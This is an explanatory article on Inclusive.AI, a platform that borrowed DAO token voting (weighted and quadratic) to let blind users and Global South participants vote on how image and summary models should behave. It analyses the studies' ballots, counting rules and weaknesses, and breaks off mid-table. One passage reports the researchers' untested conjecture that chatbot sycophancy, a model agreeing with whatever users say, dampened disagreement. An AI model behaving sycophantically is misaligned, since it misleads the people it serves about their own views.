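# Inclusive.AI: how Tanusree Sharma's platform used DAO-style voting to decide how AI should behave

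## Why the team borrowed from decentralized organizations

Inclusive.AI is a web platform on which people discussed a dispute about how an AI model should behave and then voted on what to change. Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, built it in 2023 with eight colleagues at Illinois, the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford. One of them, Yujin Kwon of Berkeley, appears as Yujin Potter in the later papers. The team most wanted to reach groups it considered underserved, and its first participants were blind people in the United States and residents of countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. It borrowed its procedures from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are online groups whose members decide by voting on proposals, usually with tokens, under rules written partly in blockchain software.

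OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E, paid for the work. In May 2023, its nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. The terms in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) required each team to build a prototype, involve at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source license. Teams could choose a policy question from a list or write their own. Sharma's team chose the listed question of how an image generator should depict people when the prompt only mentions "a CEO" or "a nurse". The results would not be binding, and OpenAI stated that developing better methods for reaching answers mattered more than the answers themselves.

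Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants, according to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). The winning team from Illinois fell well short of 500 participants. *Inclusive.AI*, the interim report that Sharma, Kwon and colleagues wrote for the funder, lists 183 people in the experiments and another 56 in a pilot.

### What a DAO is

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. It can also store programs called smart contracts, which carry out fixed rules, such as releasing a payment once a condition is met or crediting voting tokens to an account. In a DAO, one member makes a proposal and the others vote for or against it within a set period. Votes usually count in proportion to the tokens behind them.

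Compound, a protocol for lending cryptocurrency, illustrates how a DAO proposes, approves and carries out a decision. In *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found that a member needed 25,000 of Compound's tokens to make a proposal, and that a proposal needed 400,000 tokens' worth of votes to pass. Each proposal contains the transactions it calls for, so the software can execute them after the vote without an official's involvement.

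Many DAOs skip that last step. They vote through Snapshot, a web service that Inclusive.AI also used. Snapshot collects votes outside the blockchain, so voters don't pay a transaction fee. A small group of people who jointly control the organization's account must then carry out the decision. Five of the ten DAOs in the 2023 study voted outside the blockchain in this way. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, lists three risks of this method: the organization may not honor the vote, it may hold parallel votes on several platforms, and the database may not be tamper-proof.

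### The team's reasons

*Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the complaint that technology companies settle most questions of model behavior on their own. A company writes an internal policy on what its model may say or depict and trains the model to follow it, and the people affected have no formal way to take part in the decision.

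The team's example is Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what the phone's camera sees. In 2023 the app introduced Be My AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 model wrote the descriptions. The feature then stopped describing people in pictures. According to the interim report, nobody had asked the users, some of them could no longer do their routine work, and there was a public outcry. The team argues that the developers could have learned from a structured vote which way users leaned and how strongly.

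The episode is a good case for asking people first, though nothing in it requires a blockchain. It gives weaker support for letting one group's vote settle the matter, because the team itself classes the change as a decision about privacy, and the people in the photographs have an interest in that too.

Sharma also objected to the surveys, interviews and focus groups that researchers usually use to learn what users expect of AI. In Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, she says these methods "don't allow people to discuss ideas together, learn from one another" or arrive at a shared decision. A survey produces a distribution of opinions, and someone at the company still has to choose. The team also wanted a process that could be repeated as models change, whereas an interview study is usually done only once.

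OpenAI had defined a democratic process broadly, as one in which people exchange opinions, deliberate and then decide in a transparent way. Its examples included Wikipedia and Twitter's Community Notes, neither of which is a DAO.

The team chose DAOs largely because it already knew them. Sharma and several of the others had posted their study of ten DAOs in April 2023, a month before OpenAI announced the grants, and the University of Illinois project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, describes the platform as building on that research. DAOs also had a procedure for reaching decisions. A forum thread about stereotypes in pictures can run for weeks without producing a decision, but DAOs already had software for turning such a discussion into a proposal with stated options, a voting period and a result.

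DAOs also suited experiments because a voting token is only a number credited to an account. A researcher can give everyone the same number of tokens or give a few people most of them, change the formula that turns tokens into votes, and compare the results. DAOs had already tried several formulas, including quadratic voting, which requires more tokens for each additional vote for the same option. The team also had a practical use in mind for unequal voting power. A group might receive extra power on a question that affects it far more than other groups, such as one about a tool for people with visual impairments.

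DAO voting also lets people in many countries take part without saying who they are, because members usually vote under an account address. This mattered to some of the team's participants. About 16% declined to state a party affiliation, most of them in the Global South, where Sharma and colleagues note that revealing political ties can be risky. But when voters are anonymous, it is hard to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. One person can gain influence by posing as several, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The team proposes using biometrics and identity documents to address this in later versions, but those would remove much of the anonymity.

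Finally, the team expected open records to protect the vote, writing in its interim report of "eliminating any potential interference or manipulation." That was a lot to expect, since DAOs already had a history of such problems.

### The record of working DAOs

The first prominent DAO was called The DAO. It was a venture capital fund without managers, in which investors voted on which contractors' proposals to finance after curators had vetted them. The fund raised one of the largest sums in the history of crowdfunding, and in 2016, soon after it opened, an attacker drained about $50 million in cryptocurrency from it. Sharma and colleagues recount the theft and see a mismatch between the system's openness and the room it left for abuse. The theft is a limited warning for Inclusive.AI, because the platform held no treasury. It is more relevant how power ends up distributed in DAOs that have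 not been robbed, and the best evidence on that comes from the team's own members.

Their study of ten DAOs measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all voters hold the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when a single voter holds them all. They also counted the smallest number of voters who could decide an outcome together. Six of the ten show the range:

| DAO | Voters | Gini coefficient | Fewest voters able to decide |
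|---|---|---|---|
| dxDAO | 278 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Compound | 2,483 | 0.98 | 15 |
| BitDAO | 284 | 0.96 | 6 |
| Bankless | 3,234 | 0.70 | 268 |
| Proof of Humanity | 3,086 | 0.05 | 1,448 |
| Meta Gamma Delta | 19 | 0.03 | 9 |

The two DAOs at the bottom give each person one vote. In Compound, fifteen accounts out of almost 2,500 were enough. The participation rate among token holders was only 1.8% in Compound and 1.3% in BitDAO. In Compound, 88.9% of proposals from companies and well-known individuals succeeded, compared with 50% of those from small holders, but this correlation doesn't show how much of the gap the tokens themselves explain. Over time, power grew more concentrated in several of the DAOs that weight votes by tokens, and less so in the two with one vote per person.

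*Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, also found that voting power was unequal. In its sample of 100 DAOs, the average Gini coefficient was 0.794, and many were above 0.9. One holder could decide KogeCoin's votes alone, and two together could decide Curve's. Voting power was markedly more unequal in DAOs whose tokens can be bought and sold, though it is less clear whether trading causes this difference. The paper also includes a regression that accounts for the type of DAO, but the p-values printed for it are the reverse of what the text reports, probably by mistake.

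Inclusive.AI gave its tokens to participants instead of selling them, which removed the most obvious way to turn wealth into voting power. Voting power can still be unequal when tokens can't be traded. Members of dxDAO cannot sell their tokens, yet dxDAO is the most unequal case in the table. Much depends on how an organization first distributes its tokens, and this was one of two things the team varied in its experiments. Some participants voted in groups where everyone had the same number of tokens, and others in groups where 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens.

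Giving members equal tokens does not make them participate equally. When Sharma and colleagues weighted each member's tokens in Proof of Humanity by how often that member voted, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.05 to 0.73. The experiments could not have this problem because each participant received $40 for a session of about an hour that included voting. A permanent platform that relied on volunteers very likely would.

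### Whether the voting needed a blockchain

A server with an ordinary database can credit tokens to accounts, apply any formula to them and show pseudonyms instead of names. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what the two technologies can do for each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) argue that DAO voting rules in general don't strictly require a blockchain. They think the promise of a DAO lies in combining such rules with a public record that nobody can alter and software that enforces the result. They conclude that Inclusive.AI used DAOs as little more than a vehicle for voting.

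In its experiments, the team varied the voting method and the split of tokens. It never compared a vote that used blockchain tools with the same vote on a plain website, so the results cannot show that the blockchain made people trust the process more or made it safer.

Some months earlier, in the article of March 2026, Sharma and colleagues had set out their own position, a hybrid design in which discussion stays off the blockchain, where it is fast and cheap, while proposals and votes go onto it, so that anyone can verify the outcome and nobody can tamper with it. This is hard to reconcile with what they wrote in 2023. According to the interim report, smart contracts issued the tokens and participants signed their votes with a digital key, but Snapshot collected the votes, and the team's own study of DAOs notes that Snapshot does not run on a blockchain. The signatures still let an outsider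 check that a given ballot came from a given account, but they do not prove that no ballots are missing. A website can also use digital signatures without a blockchain.

Tamper resistance would matter most if a company held a vote about its own product, which did not happen in the experiments. Blind users who were angry about Be My AI might well distrust a count on the servers of the firm responsible for the change, and a ledger outside the firm's control would remove that worry. It would also introduce a new one, because DAO votes are generally public. One DAO member whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed had not wanted to vote against a proposal for fear of damaging their reputation. Allen and colleagues report that concern about peer pressure and bribery has led some DAOs to consider secret ballots.

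The clearest difference between a DAO and an online poll is that a DAO can enforce its votes, and Inclusive.AI could not borrow that ability. A vote in Compound can change Compound because its members govern software on a blockchain. DALL·E runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and no smart contract can retrain it. Allen and colleagues sketch a substitute, in which developers put down a deposit and lose it unless they can prove that they trained a model as the voters decided. Such proofs are still far from possible for the largest models. In January 2024 OpenAI announced its own "Collective Alignment" team to work public input into its systems, but the company still decided what to do with a vote.

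## How disputes about AI behavior were presented and discussed

The team presented participants with two disputes, which it called value topics. One was about the people an image generator draws when the prompt includes little detail about them, and the other was about a chatbot's summary of a political video. In both studies, participants looked at an AI model's output, discussed it with a chatbot and then with other participants, and finally voted on how to change the model.

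### A nurse and a CEO

Participants in the first study saw a picture that DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO". Their comments suggest that the nurse in the picture was a woman. They then answered yes, no or maybe to the question "Would you want this to be presented in a different way?"

A chatbot asked participants to explain their answers, because two people who both said "yes" might object to different things in the picture, such as the nurse's sex. It asked again when a reply was vague, and it helped people who had no settled view put one into words.

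Participants then talked in a forum with others who would later vote under the same rules. They could raise any topic, and anyone short of ideas could choose one the team had prepared after a pilot with 56 people from the United States and the Global South.

The vote was on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model", which had four options:

1. Leave the model unchanged.
2. Draw on additional information about the user.
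3. Track each user's preferences and apply them.
4. Have requests carry specific flags or tags.

These options are ways of handling a vague prompt, not positions on what a nurse should look like. Under the second and third, the model would fill in missing details using information about the person asking. Under the fourth, that person would presumably mark what they want. People in Bangladesh and the United States would therefore not have to agree on one picture. But the options left out part of the dispute, because voters could not choose to have the generator show male and female nurses equally often regardless of who was asking.

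The same goes for people who wanted several different images for each prompt, a wish that came up repeatedly in the discussions. Participants also objected to personalization, which two of the four options involve. Some feared for their privacy, and others worried that pictures tailored to their profile would show them less of other cultures and races.

In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues say that they derived the voting options from participants' conversations with the chatbot and with each other. But the options can hardly have come from every voter's conversations. The study ran in two rounds, first with people from the Global South and then with blind people in the United States, and both groups voted on the same list. Because the discussion and the vote took place in the same short session, anything the blind participants said in the forum probably came too late to change the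 options on their ballot.

Neither the interim report nor the main text of the 2026 article explains how blind participants received the picture. They presumably relied on a description, and its wording would have mattered. If it mentioned only a nurse and a CEO, without a word such as "she" to indicate the nurse's gender, it would have hidden the stereotype.

### Six minutes of a presidential debate

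The second value topic was more openly political. For *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), 114 people in the United States judged how ChatGPT interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

The team first interviewed ten journalists and media scholars, found through personal contacts and word of mouth, to get advice on choosing a video and a baseline of how professionals read such material. The interviewees watched debate footage, interpreted it themselves and then commented on ChatGPT's summary of it. They advised the team to choose a clip with a range of political positions, because reporters and video makers tend to pick material that fits their own views.

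One journalist said she would report that the debate was less about the issues than about one candidate trying to undermine the other. Another would check the candidates' figures and watch for signs of nervousness. They thought ChatGPT's summary left out too much. The first journalist said it was factually correct but omitted the conflict and the personal attacks. Another said it lacked the speakers' tone and some background on the debate. A third thought it would help viewers who could not follow the fast exchanges, but was unsure whether it was biased.

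The public went through much the same steps as in the nurse study. Participants answered the question "Do you find the interpretation useful?" and discussed their answer with GPT-4, which received each new message together with the earlier ones so that the conversation held together. They then joined a live group chat. The suggested topics, which came out of a pilot with 20 people, were that the interpretation could be clearer, more comprehensive, more objective or more in-depth. The pilot also supplied the four options for the vote:

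1. Keep the current model.
2. Provide more specific facts.
3. Integrate a user feedback loop.
4. Analyze the speakers' emotions and sentiment.

These options address the dispute more directly, because two of them concern what a summary should contain. But the second, "more specific facts", could mean either more detail about what the candidates said or a check on whether it was true, and participants disagreed sharply about whether they wanted such checks.

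In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, the version published in 2025, Sharma, Potter and colleagues write that the journalists emphasized emotion and narrative, while the public put factual clarity, objectivity and emotional neutrality first. The interviews and transcripts show a smaller divide. Journalists also cared about facts, and one described running reverse searches on images and videos to confirm that they were reliable. Members of the public often complained that the summary had missed the anger, and the option to analyze emotion came second in their vote. The ten journalists, all from the researchers' own circles, were also too few to represent their profession.

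A diagram in the 2025 paper suggests one reason the summary was so flat. The team split the video into still images and an ".srt" subtitle file. If the model received only the subtitles and not the audio, it could not have described tone of voice. One participant came close to guessing this, complaining that people could read the subtitles instead of using AI.

### What participants thought of stereotypes

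Neither group in the nurse study rejected stereotypes outright. A participant from the Global South argued that stereotypes can be useful because they make clear what a picture shows, and anyone who wants a different picture can ask for one. An American participant thought images should reflect statistics and that a female nurse made sense because "86% of nurses are women". This participant also wanted several images to choose from and thought the AI should challenge a stereotype only when asked. A few participants instead put representation above statistical accuracy.

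Statistical accuracy is an ambiguous standard. If 86% of nurses are women, a generator that draws a woman every time misrepresents the profession as a whole, even though each picture shows the most likely case. A generator that matched the statistics would draw a man about one time in seven. Statistics also differ between countries. Many participants from the Global South said that nurses in their countries were mostly women, and one said all of them were.

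Sharma and colleagues also report in their 2026 article that participants from the Global South tended to accept a middle ground, with some diversity in the pictures but not so much that it puzzles the user. Those in the United States wanted the AI to be either fully accurate or open about its inaccuracies. Some participants from the Global South, but none from the United States, remarked that it was odd for the nurse to stand so close to the CEO. One said this would look more normal if the CEO were a patient.

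The team treats the remark about distance as a sign of different social norms, but the American participants were blind and had no reason to comment on how close the two figures stood unless a description told them. Every comparison between the groups has the same problem. The groups differed in both country and sight, and the study included no sighted Americans or blind participants from the Global South, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

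The article also describes the difference inconsistently. According to its results section, Americans had less tolerance for inaccurate output. In the discussion section, they had less tolerance for pictures that show nurses as women, which hardly fits the American who cited the 86%.

Blind participants in particular stressed that AI should represent people with disabilities as well as different ethnic groups. To avoid stereotypes, one participant suggested a standard for which things to mention, such as objects, colors, clothes and facial expressions, but admitted to having no definitive answer. The suggestion sounds more like a rule for describing pictures than for generating them, which makes it similar to the dispute over Be My AI.

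### Talking to a chatbot and talking to people

In the nurse study, participants tended to give the chatbot scattered, isolated opinions. Their answers were more considered and conflicted more often when they talked with other people. Participants in the debate study likewise had short exchanges in the chatbot sessions and longer arguments in the groups.

Fact-checking produced the clearest disagreement. After one participant called it desirable, another said they wouldn't look for it in a video analysis. Others replied that it was crucial, and somebody pointed out that fact-checkers can be biased too. Participants also disagreed about whether the summary should convey emotion. Some wanted it to include who had been rude or interrupted, while one was glad to get the information without the arguing and thought this would help people who are tired or hard of hearing. On neutrality, one participant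 wished the AI would acknowledge that Trump had not behaved well in the discussion, and another suspected it of favoring Obamacare.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot sessions may have contained less conflict because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user says. They did not test this conjecture. In 2023, they wrote that their observations "may shed light" on the problem. The 2026 article omits the "may" but adds no experiment on the point.

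A simpler explanation is that the chatbot's job was to clarify a person's views, so there was little reason for it to oppose them. Each chatbot conversation also included only one person, so people could not disagree with each other there. The order of the stages matters too, because everyone was supposed to talk to the chatbot first and had therefore already thought about the subject by the time they reached the group. A fair test would send some people to the group first and compare an agreeable chatbot with one instructed to argue.

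In the debate study, Sharma and colleagues note that people began their chatbot sessions by praising the summary and criticized it later, whereas the groups went straight to its faults. The prompts alone might have produced much of this difference in tone, because the first question in the chatbot session was whether the summary was useful, while all four topics suggested to the groups were ways to improve it.

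The 2026 article also offers a plot as evidence that opinions were more scattered in the chatbot sessions than in the groups. Sharma and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings got similar numbers, and then sorted the messages into four clusters. One contained comparisons between the nurse and the CEO, another reflections on bias and harm, a third instructions for changing the picture, and the fourth mostly short replies such as acknowledgments and refusals. The clusters reasonably summarize what people typed, but the plot cannot support the comparison with the groups because it contains only messages to the chatbot.

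In the debate study, the chatbot sessions produced more specific suggestions than the group discussions did. One person wanted the two candidates' positions side by side, and another wanted false statements in red and true ones in green. Sharma and colleagues observe that people in these sessions proposed ways to improve the summary instead of only pointing out what it lacked. A company might learn more from the chatbot if it wants product ideas, though it would learn more from the group about where users disagree.

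It is unclear how much the discussions changed people's votes. In exit interviews for the nurse study, participants said that hearing others helped them understand the issue and find possible compromises, but many also said they voted according to their own preferences. The team does not report how many people changed their minds. It generally presents its transcript findings as themes and quotations without numbers, so readers cannot tell how common most of these opinions were.

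### Who set the agenda

Participants in Inclusive.AI could not submit proposals, as members of a DAO can. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, explaining that the nurse study simulated a situation in which "AI actors", apparently a model's developers, create the proposal. In their 2024 paper on the debate clip, they add that options taken from a pilot may not meet participants' changing needs.

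Restricting participants to a fixed set of options made sense for an experiment, since comparing voting rules requires every group to vote on the same options. But it is a serious weakness in a model for governing AI, because whoever writes the options can decide much of the result before anyone votes. For example, a ballot with two kinds of personalization and no option for showing everyone varied pictures makes some form of personalization more likely to do well.

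In later versions, the team would let participants develop proposals with help from an AI. The community would then respond in "temperature checks", informal polls that DAOs use to see whether an idea has support before a formal vote. The team also suggests that an impartial AI could guide the group discussions, for which participants had only static instructions. But if the team is right about sycophancy, such a guide might play down the disagreements that made the groups useful.

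The 2026 article also describes how users could choose what to dispute themselves. Sharma and colleagues imagine a "Challenge this Response" button in products such as ChatGPT that would let people flag answers they found biased, unclear or harmful. The button could open a page where users suggest alternatives, discuss them in real time and vote on improvements. The developer could then use the contested answers and the votes to adjust the model over time.

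This would replace the researchers' chosen examples with problems people had run into. Users of Be My AI could have challenged a missing description of a person as soon as they noticed it. But somebody would still have to decide which complaints deserve a discussion and who may join it. Organized groups could also flag answers they merely dislike.

Some disputes also suit a vote better than others. In one of the team's examples, an AI misinterprets a politician's statement in a video, and users could debate the tone and context. The other example is misleading information about vaccine safety, which patients, public health experts and ethicists would discuss. Users can reasonably vote on how a chatbot should present the evidence about a vaccine, but whether the vaccine is safe is a medical question, and the experts' answer should count for more than the vote.

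## How tokens became votes

Participants did not need to know anything about blockchains. They signed in with an email address through Web3Auth, an outside login service that also created a digital wallet for each of them. A wallet holds the secret key its owner uses to sign messages, and this type splits the key so that no single computer has to hold all of it. After the discussions, participants opened a page that showed the proposal, the voting method and their voting power. They could ask a chatbot about the method if it confused them. They divided their tokens among the options and pressed "Cast Vote". According to Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper, the software then signed the ballot with the participant's key and sent it to Snapshot.

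Two smart contracts added the tokens to each participant's account. The contracts ran on Optimism, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain at lower cost. On Snapshot, the team set up a separate "space" for each of the four experimental groups, each with its own voting rule, and allowed anyone with tokens to vote. In the debate study, voting stayed open for 48 hours.

Snapshot records how many tokens each account holds when someone submits a proposal and ignores later transfers, according to Tally, a maker of voting software for DAOs. This stops people from voting and then passing their tokens to a friend to vote with again. It is probably why the team issued the tokens before creating the proposal.

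The token balances were therefore on a blockchain, but the ballots almost certainly were not, despite what the team's later papers suggest. The 2025 paper says that using Snapshot made all the processes transparent on the blockchain, and the 2026 article by Sharma and colleagues describes the hybrid design as recording votes there. But the article cites Snapshot's own documentation for this design, and Snapshot ballots normally go into a decentralized file store such as IPFS, which is not a blockchain. Tally points out that someone trusted must still count these ballots.

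Snapshot does have a product that puts votes on a blockchain. The Ethereum project's listing *Snapshot* says the developers added this product, Snapshot X, later. The 2026 description would fit Snapshot X, but none of the team's three accounts mentions it.

The 2025 paper also says auditors could see which arguments people made before a decision. But the discussions ran through the team's own server, so an auditor would have to get them from the team.

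### The two counting rules

Suppose that the voters put t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ tokens on an option. Its total under weighted voting is

W = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and its total under quadratic voting is

Q = √t₁ + √t₂ + … + √tₙ

Four tokens from one person are worth 4 votes under the first rule and 2 under the second, quadratic rule. Under the quadratic rule, a second vote for the same option takes three more tokens, and a third takes another five.

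The team often calls weighted voting "ranked", which is misleading. Someone who gives four options 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens has put them in order, but the count uses the amounts. Snapshot's *Voting types* lists ranked-choice voting as a different method, in which voters submit only an order. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the software eliminates the one with the fewest and moves those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until an option has a majority. Weighted voting has no elimination rounds, so an option can win with 30% of the tokens. The team used weighted voting, since it reported results as the share of tokens people gave to each option. The 2026 article also defines the method in nearly the same words as Snapshot's entry on weighted voting.

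Snapshot's quadratic count has an extra step. It adds up the square roots for each option, squares that sum, and then scales the results to match the total number of tokens. In Snapshot's example, Alice puts 9 tokens on option A, Bob puts 4 on option B, and Maria and John put 1 each on B:

| Count | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 9 tokens (60%) | 6 tokens (40%) |
| Sum of square roots | 3 votes (43%) | 4 votes (57%) |
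| Snapshot's quadratic result | 36% | 64% |

Squaring the sums widens the winner's lead but cannot change who wins, because the larger sum also has the larger square. Snapshot took the idea from quadratic funding, in which a sponsor uses the squared sum to decide how much money to add to small donations. In its papers, the team gives only the simple square-root rule and does not say which Snapshot setting it used. Percentages from a quadratic vote on Snapshot may therefore exaggerate the winner's lead.

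Many DAOs use a simpler rule that is easy to confuse with quadratic voting. According to Gitcoin, a platform for funding public goods, DAOs on Snapshot often take the square root of each member's whole token balance. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) call this "square-root voting" in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* and say that organizations generally use it for yes-or-no decisions. A member with 16 tokens would have 4 votes in total and could give one to each of four options. Under quadratic voting, the same member could put 4 tokens on each option and get 2 votes for each, or 8 in all.

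### Ten voters and 100 tokens

If ten people share 100 tokens under the 20/80 distribution, two of them hold 40 each and the other eight hold 2.5 each. If each person puts all their tokens on one option, those two control 80% of the weighted votes.

In a quadratic vote, each of the two has √40, or about 6.32 votes, while each of the others has √2.5, or about 1.58. Together the two have 12.65 of the 25.3 votes. That is exactly half, so they lose their majority but still have as much say as the other eight combined. The same would be true in a group of any size with a 20/80 split. Each favored voter has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, and therefore four times as many votes, but there are four times as many of the others.

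If all ten people have 10 tokens and each backs a single option, the square root makes no difference to anyone's share. It matters only when some voters concentrate their tokens and others spread them. In the next table, four people put all their tokens on option A. The other six prefer B, but in two of the three cases they also give some tokens to other options. The second column shows the result if each person could choose only one option.

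| How each of the six divides 10 tokens | One choice each | Weighted | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on B | B wins, 6 to 4 | B wins, 60 to 40 | B wins, 19.0 to 12.6 |
| 6 on B, 4 on C | B wins, 6 to 4 | A wins, 40 to 36 | B wins, 14.7 to 12.6 |
| 4 on B, 3 on C, 3 on D | B wins, 6 to 4 | A wins, 40 to 24 | A wins, 12.6 to 12.0 |

Quadratic voting gives a determined minority a better chance than a vote where each person picks one option, but a worse chance than weighted voting. It also reduces support less than weighted voting does when people split their tokens between two similar options. Someone who divides 10 tokens equally gives each option 50% of the support that all 10 would give a single option under weighted voting, but 71% under quadratic voting. This could matter on the nurse ballot, where two of the four options involved personalization.

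### Why the square root

The theory behind quadratic voting comes from Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl. *Why does Quadratic Voting take square roots?* (2023), a short explanation of their model, starts from an ordinary vote between two options, where everyone gets one vote regardless of how much they care about the result. Lalley and Weyl wanted a rule under which people would buy votes in proportion to how much they cared.

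Suppose v votes cost v² tokens. One more vote costs roughly 2v tokens, so the price rises steadily with the number already bought. People keep buying until another vote costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who values a vote twice as much as another person therefore buys about twice as many. Adding up everyone's votes shows which option people want more overall, taking into account both their number and how strongly they feel. At a fixed price per vote, anyone who valued a vote above that price would have reason to spend everything.

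The argument assumes that voters have about the same chance of changing the result and that tokens are worth saving. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* describes the usual arrangement, in which voters divide a budget of credits among different questions, so spending more on one leaves less for the others.

Inclusive.AI asked its voters only one question, and their tokens had no other use. Snapshot divides all of a person's voting power among the options they choose, so nobody could hold any back. The ballots could therefore show how strongly a person preferred one option to another, but not whether blind participants cared more about the dispute than others did. Measuring such differences is the main reason for using quadratic voting.

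### Why the team chose these rules

The team chose weighted voting because DAOs commonly use it. It added quadratic voting because, in its view, traditional ways of counting votes tend to override strongly held minority opinions. That is a good reason to prefer quadratic voting to a vote with one choice each. But when everyone has the same number of tokens, weighted voting does more for a determined minority, so the argument is a poor reason to choose quadratic voting over it. The team also argued that quadratic voting helps people who have few tokens. This argument is stronger, but it applies only to the groups with a 20/80 split.

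In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues say that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than they would have had under one person, one vote, but neither study included a group that voted that way. The team left out single-choice voting and approval voting, in which people can give full support to several options, because it said more methods would have required many more participants. Testing both under equal and 20/80 token distributions would have divided the 177 people in the 2026 article into eight groups of about 22. But the team could have added only one group, with equal tokens and a single choice each, and kept about 35 people per group. That group would have been the most useful addition because it is the closest to an ordinary election.

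The team's reasons for the 20/80 distribution changed. In the interim report, the favored 20% were "early adopters", who often hold more tokens in a DAO because they joined first. The 2025 paper keeps this explanation but also presents the distribution as a warning about letting a few influential people make the decisions. The 2026 article instead describes the extra tokens as a way to protect minorities whom a feature especially affects.

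The experiments could test what happens when a few people hold most of the tokens, but not what happens when an affected group gets extra weight. Every participant in the second round of the nurse study was blind, so the 20/80 split gave some blind people more power than others. Testing the 2026 rationale would have required blind and sighted people to vote together, with the extra tokens going to the blind participants.

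The two measures for helping minorities also work against each other. If two blind users in a group of ten received 80 of the 100 tokens to protect their interests, quadratic voting would cut their share of the votes from 80% to 50%. A designer aiming for a certain share would have to account for the square root when handing out tokens.

### Fake accounts and bought votes

Quadratic voting rewards people for pretending to be several voters. Sixteen tokens in one account give 4 votes, but the same tokens split evenly over four accounts give 8. Split over sixteen accounts, they give 16 votes, the same number they would give under weighted voting, where splitting tokens gains nothing. Snapshot warns that large holders may split their tokens this way, and Ballandies and colleagues conclude that quadratic voting needs a reliable way to check who is voting.

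Inclusive.AI gave tokens to each account, so someone who registered with four email addresses might have received four allotments, which would have given them more voting power under either rule. The team screened people before inviting them to the studies, but it did not test how well the platform would resist someone determined to cheat.

Besides identity checks, the team suggests reputation scores for later versions. A funding appeal, Gitcoin's *InclusiveAI*, also lists "proof of personhood" as future work. It would use zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that could let people show they are real, unique individuals without revealing who they are. This would suit anonymous voting better than a passport check.

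Identity checks would not stop real people from selling their votes. Someone who has already put 16 tokens on an option gains only about an eighth of a vote by adding another, but another person's first token on that option adds a whole vote. Paying an indifferent stranger to support the option can therefore be much cheaper than acquiring more tokens. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that such a black market is very hard to suppress. They suggested that language models could simulate the voters, since software can prevent simulated voters from trading. That would mean giving up the vote by actual people, and the team did not try it in either study.

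### Connected voters and random panels

In 2026, the team also acknowledged that quadratic voting may give small groups more influence than their share of the population justifies. In the last row of the table above, for example, four people defeat six. Whether that is unfair depends partly on why the six spread their tokens. They may have cared little about the outcome, or they may have liked several similar options.

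One possible remedy is plural quadratic voting, which gives less weight to agreement among people who are connected to each other. Suppose four friends each put 4 tokens on the same option. Ordinary quadratic voting gives them 8 votes in total. If the software treated them as one person with 16 tokens, they would have only 4 votes, and a partial discount would give them between 4 and 8. An option would then do better with support from several unconnected groups than from one close circle. The discount would also make fake accounts and bought votes less useful, if the software could detect the connections.

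The funding appeal gives another reason for the method. People often vote partly to benefit friends and relatives. If those friends and relatives vote too, the count may include their interests twice, which can distort the result.

The discount could hurt the people Inclusive.AI was meant to help. Blind users who know each other through the same organizations may agree because they have the same problem with a product, yet their votes would count for less. The software would also need information about who knows whom, which participants might not want to share. Gitcoin lists donations of $38.77 for the project. The appeal gives no formula for the discount, and neither study tested the method.

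The team also proposed limiting any one group's power with a "governance jury", a rotating panel of randomly chosen people. Nobody could buy a seat, and an organized group could not keep control from one panel to the next. Fake accounts would still be a problem, because ten of them would give their owner ten chances of being chosen.

A purely random panel could also leave out the minorities the team wanted to hear from. If one user in a hundred were blind, a panel of 50 would have no blind members about 60% of the time. The organizers could reserve seats for blind users, but they would have to decide how many, much as they would with extra tokens. The team has suggested these panels only as future work.

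## What changed when the voting rules changed

In both studies, the platform randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Each group combined a voting rule (weighted or quadratic) with a token distribution (equal or 20/80). Participants knew their own rule and voting power but not which group they were in. After voting, they filled in a survey about the process.

The nurse study had 177 participants: 102 people from the Global South in the first round and 75 blind people in the United States in the second. The debate study had 114 US residents. Each group had only 18 to 30 people, so chance alone could produce sizable differences between groups. The votes also don't show what blind people or residents of the Global South want in general. The team recruited for the nurse study through its own contacts, Facebook and direct messages. About 77% of the participants were under 35,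 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and half used tools such as ChatGPT almost every day.

### How people divided their tokens

In the nurse study, people gave these average shares of their tokens to the four options:

| Group | People | No change | Use information about the user | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
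| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
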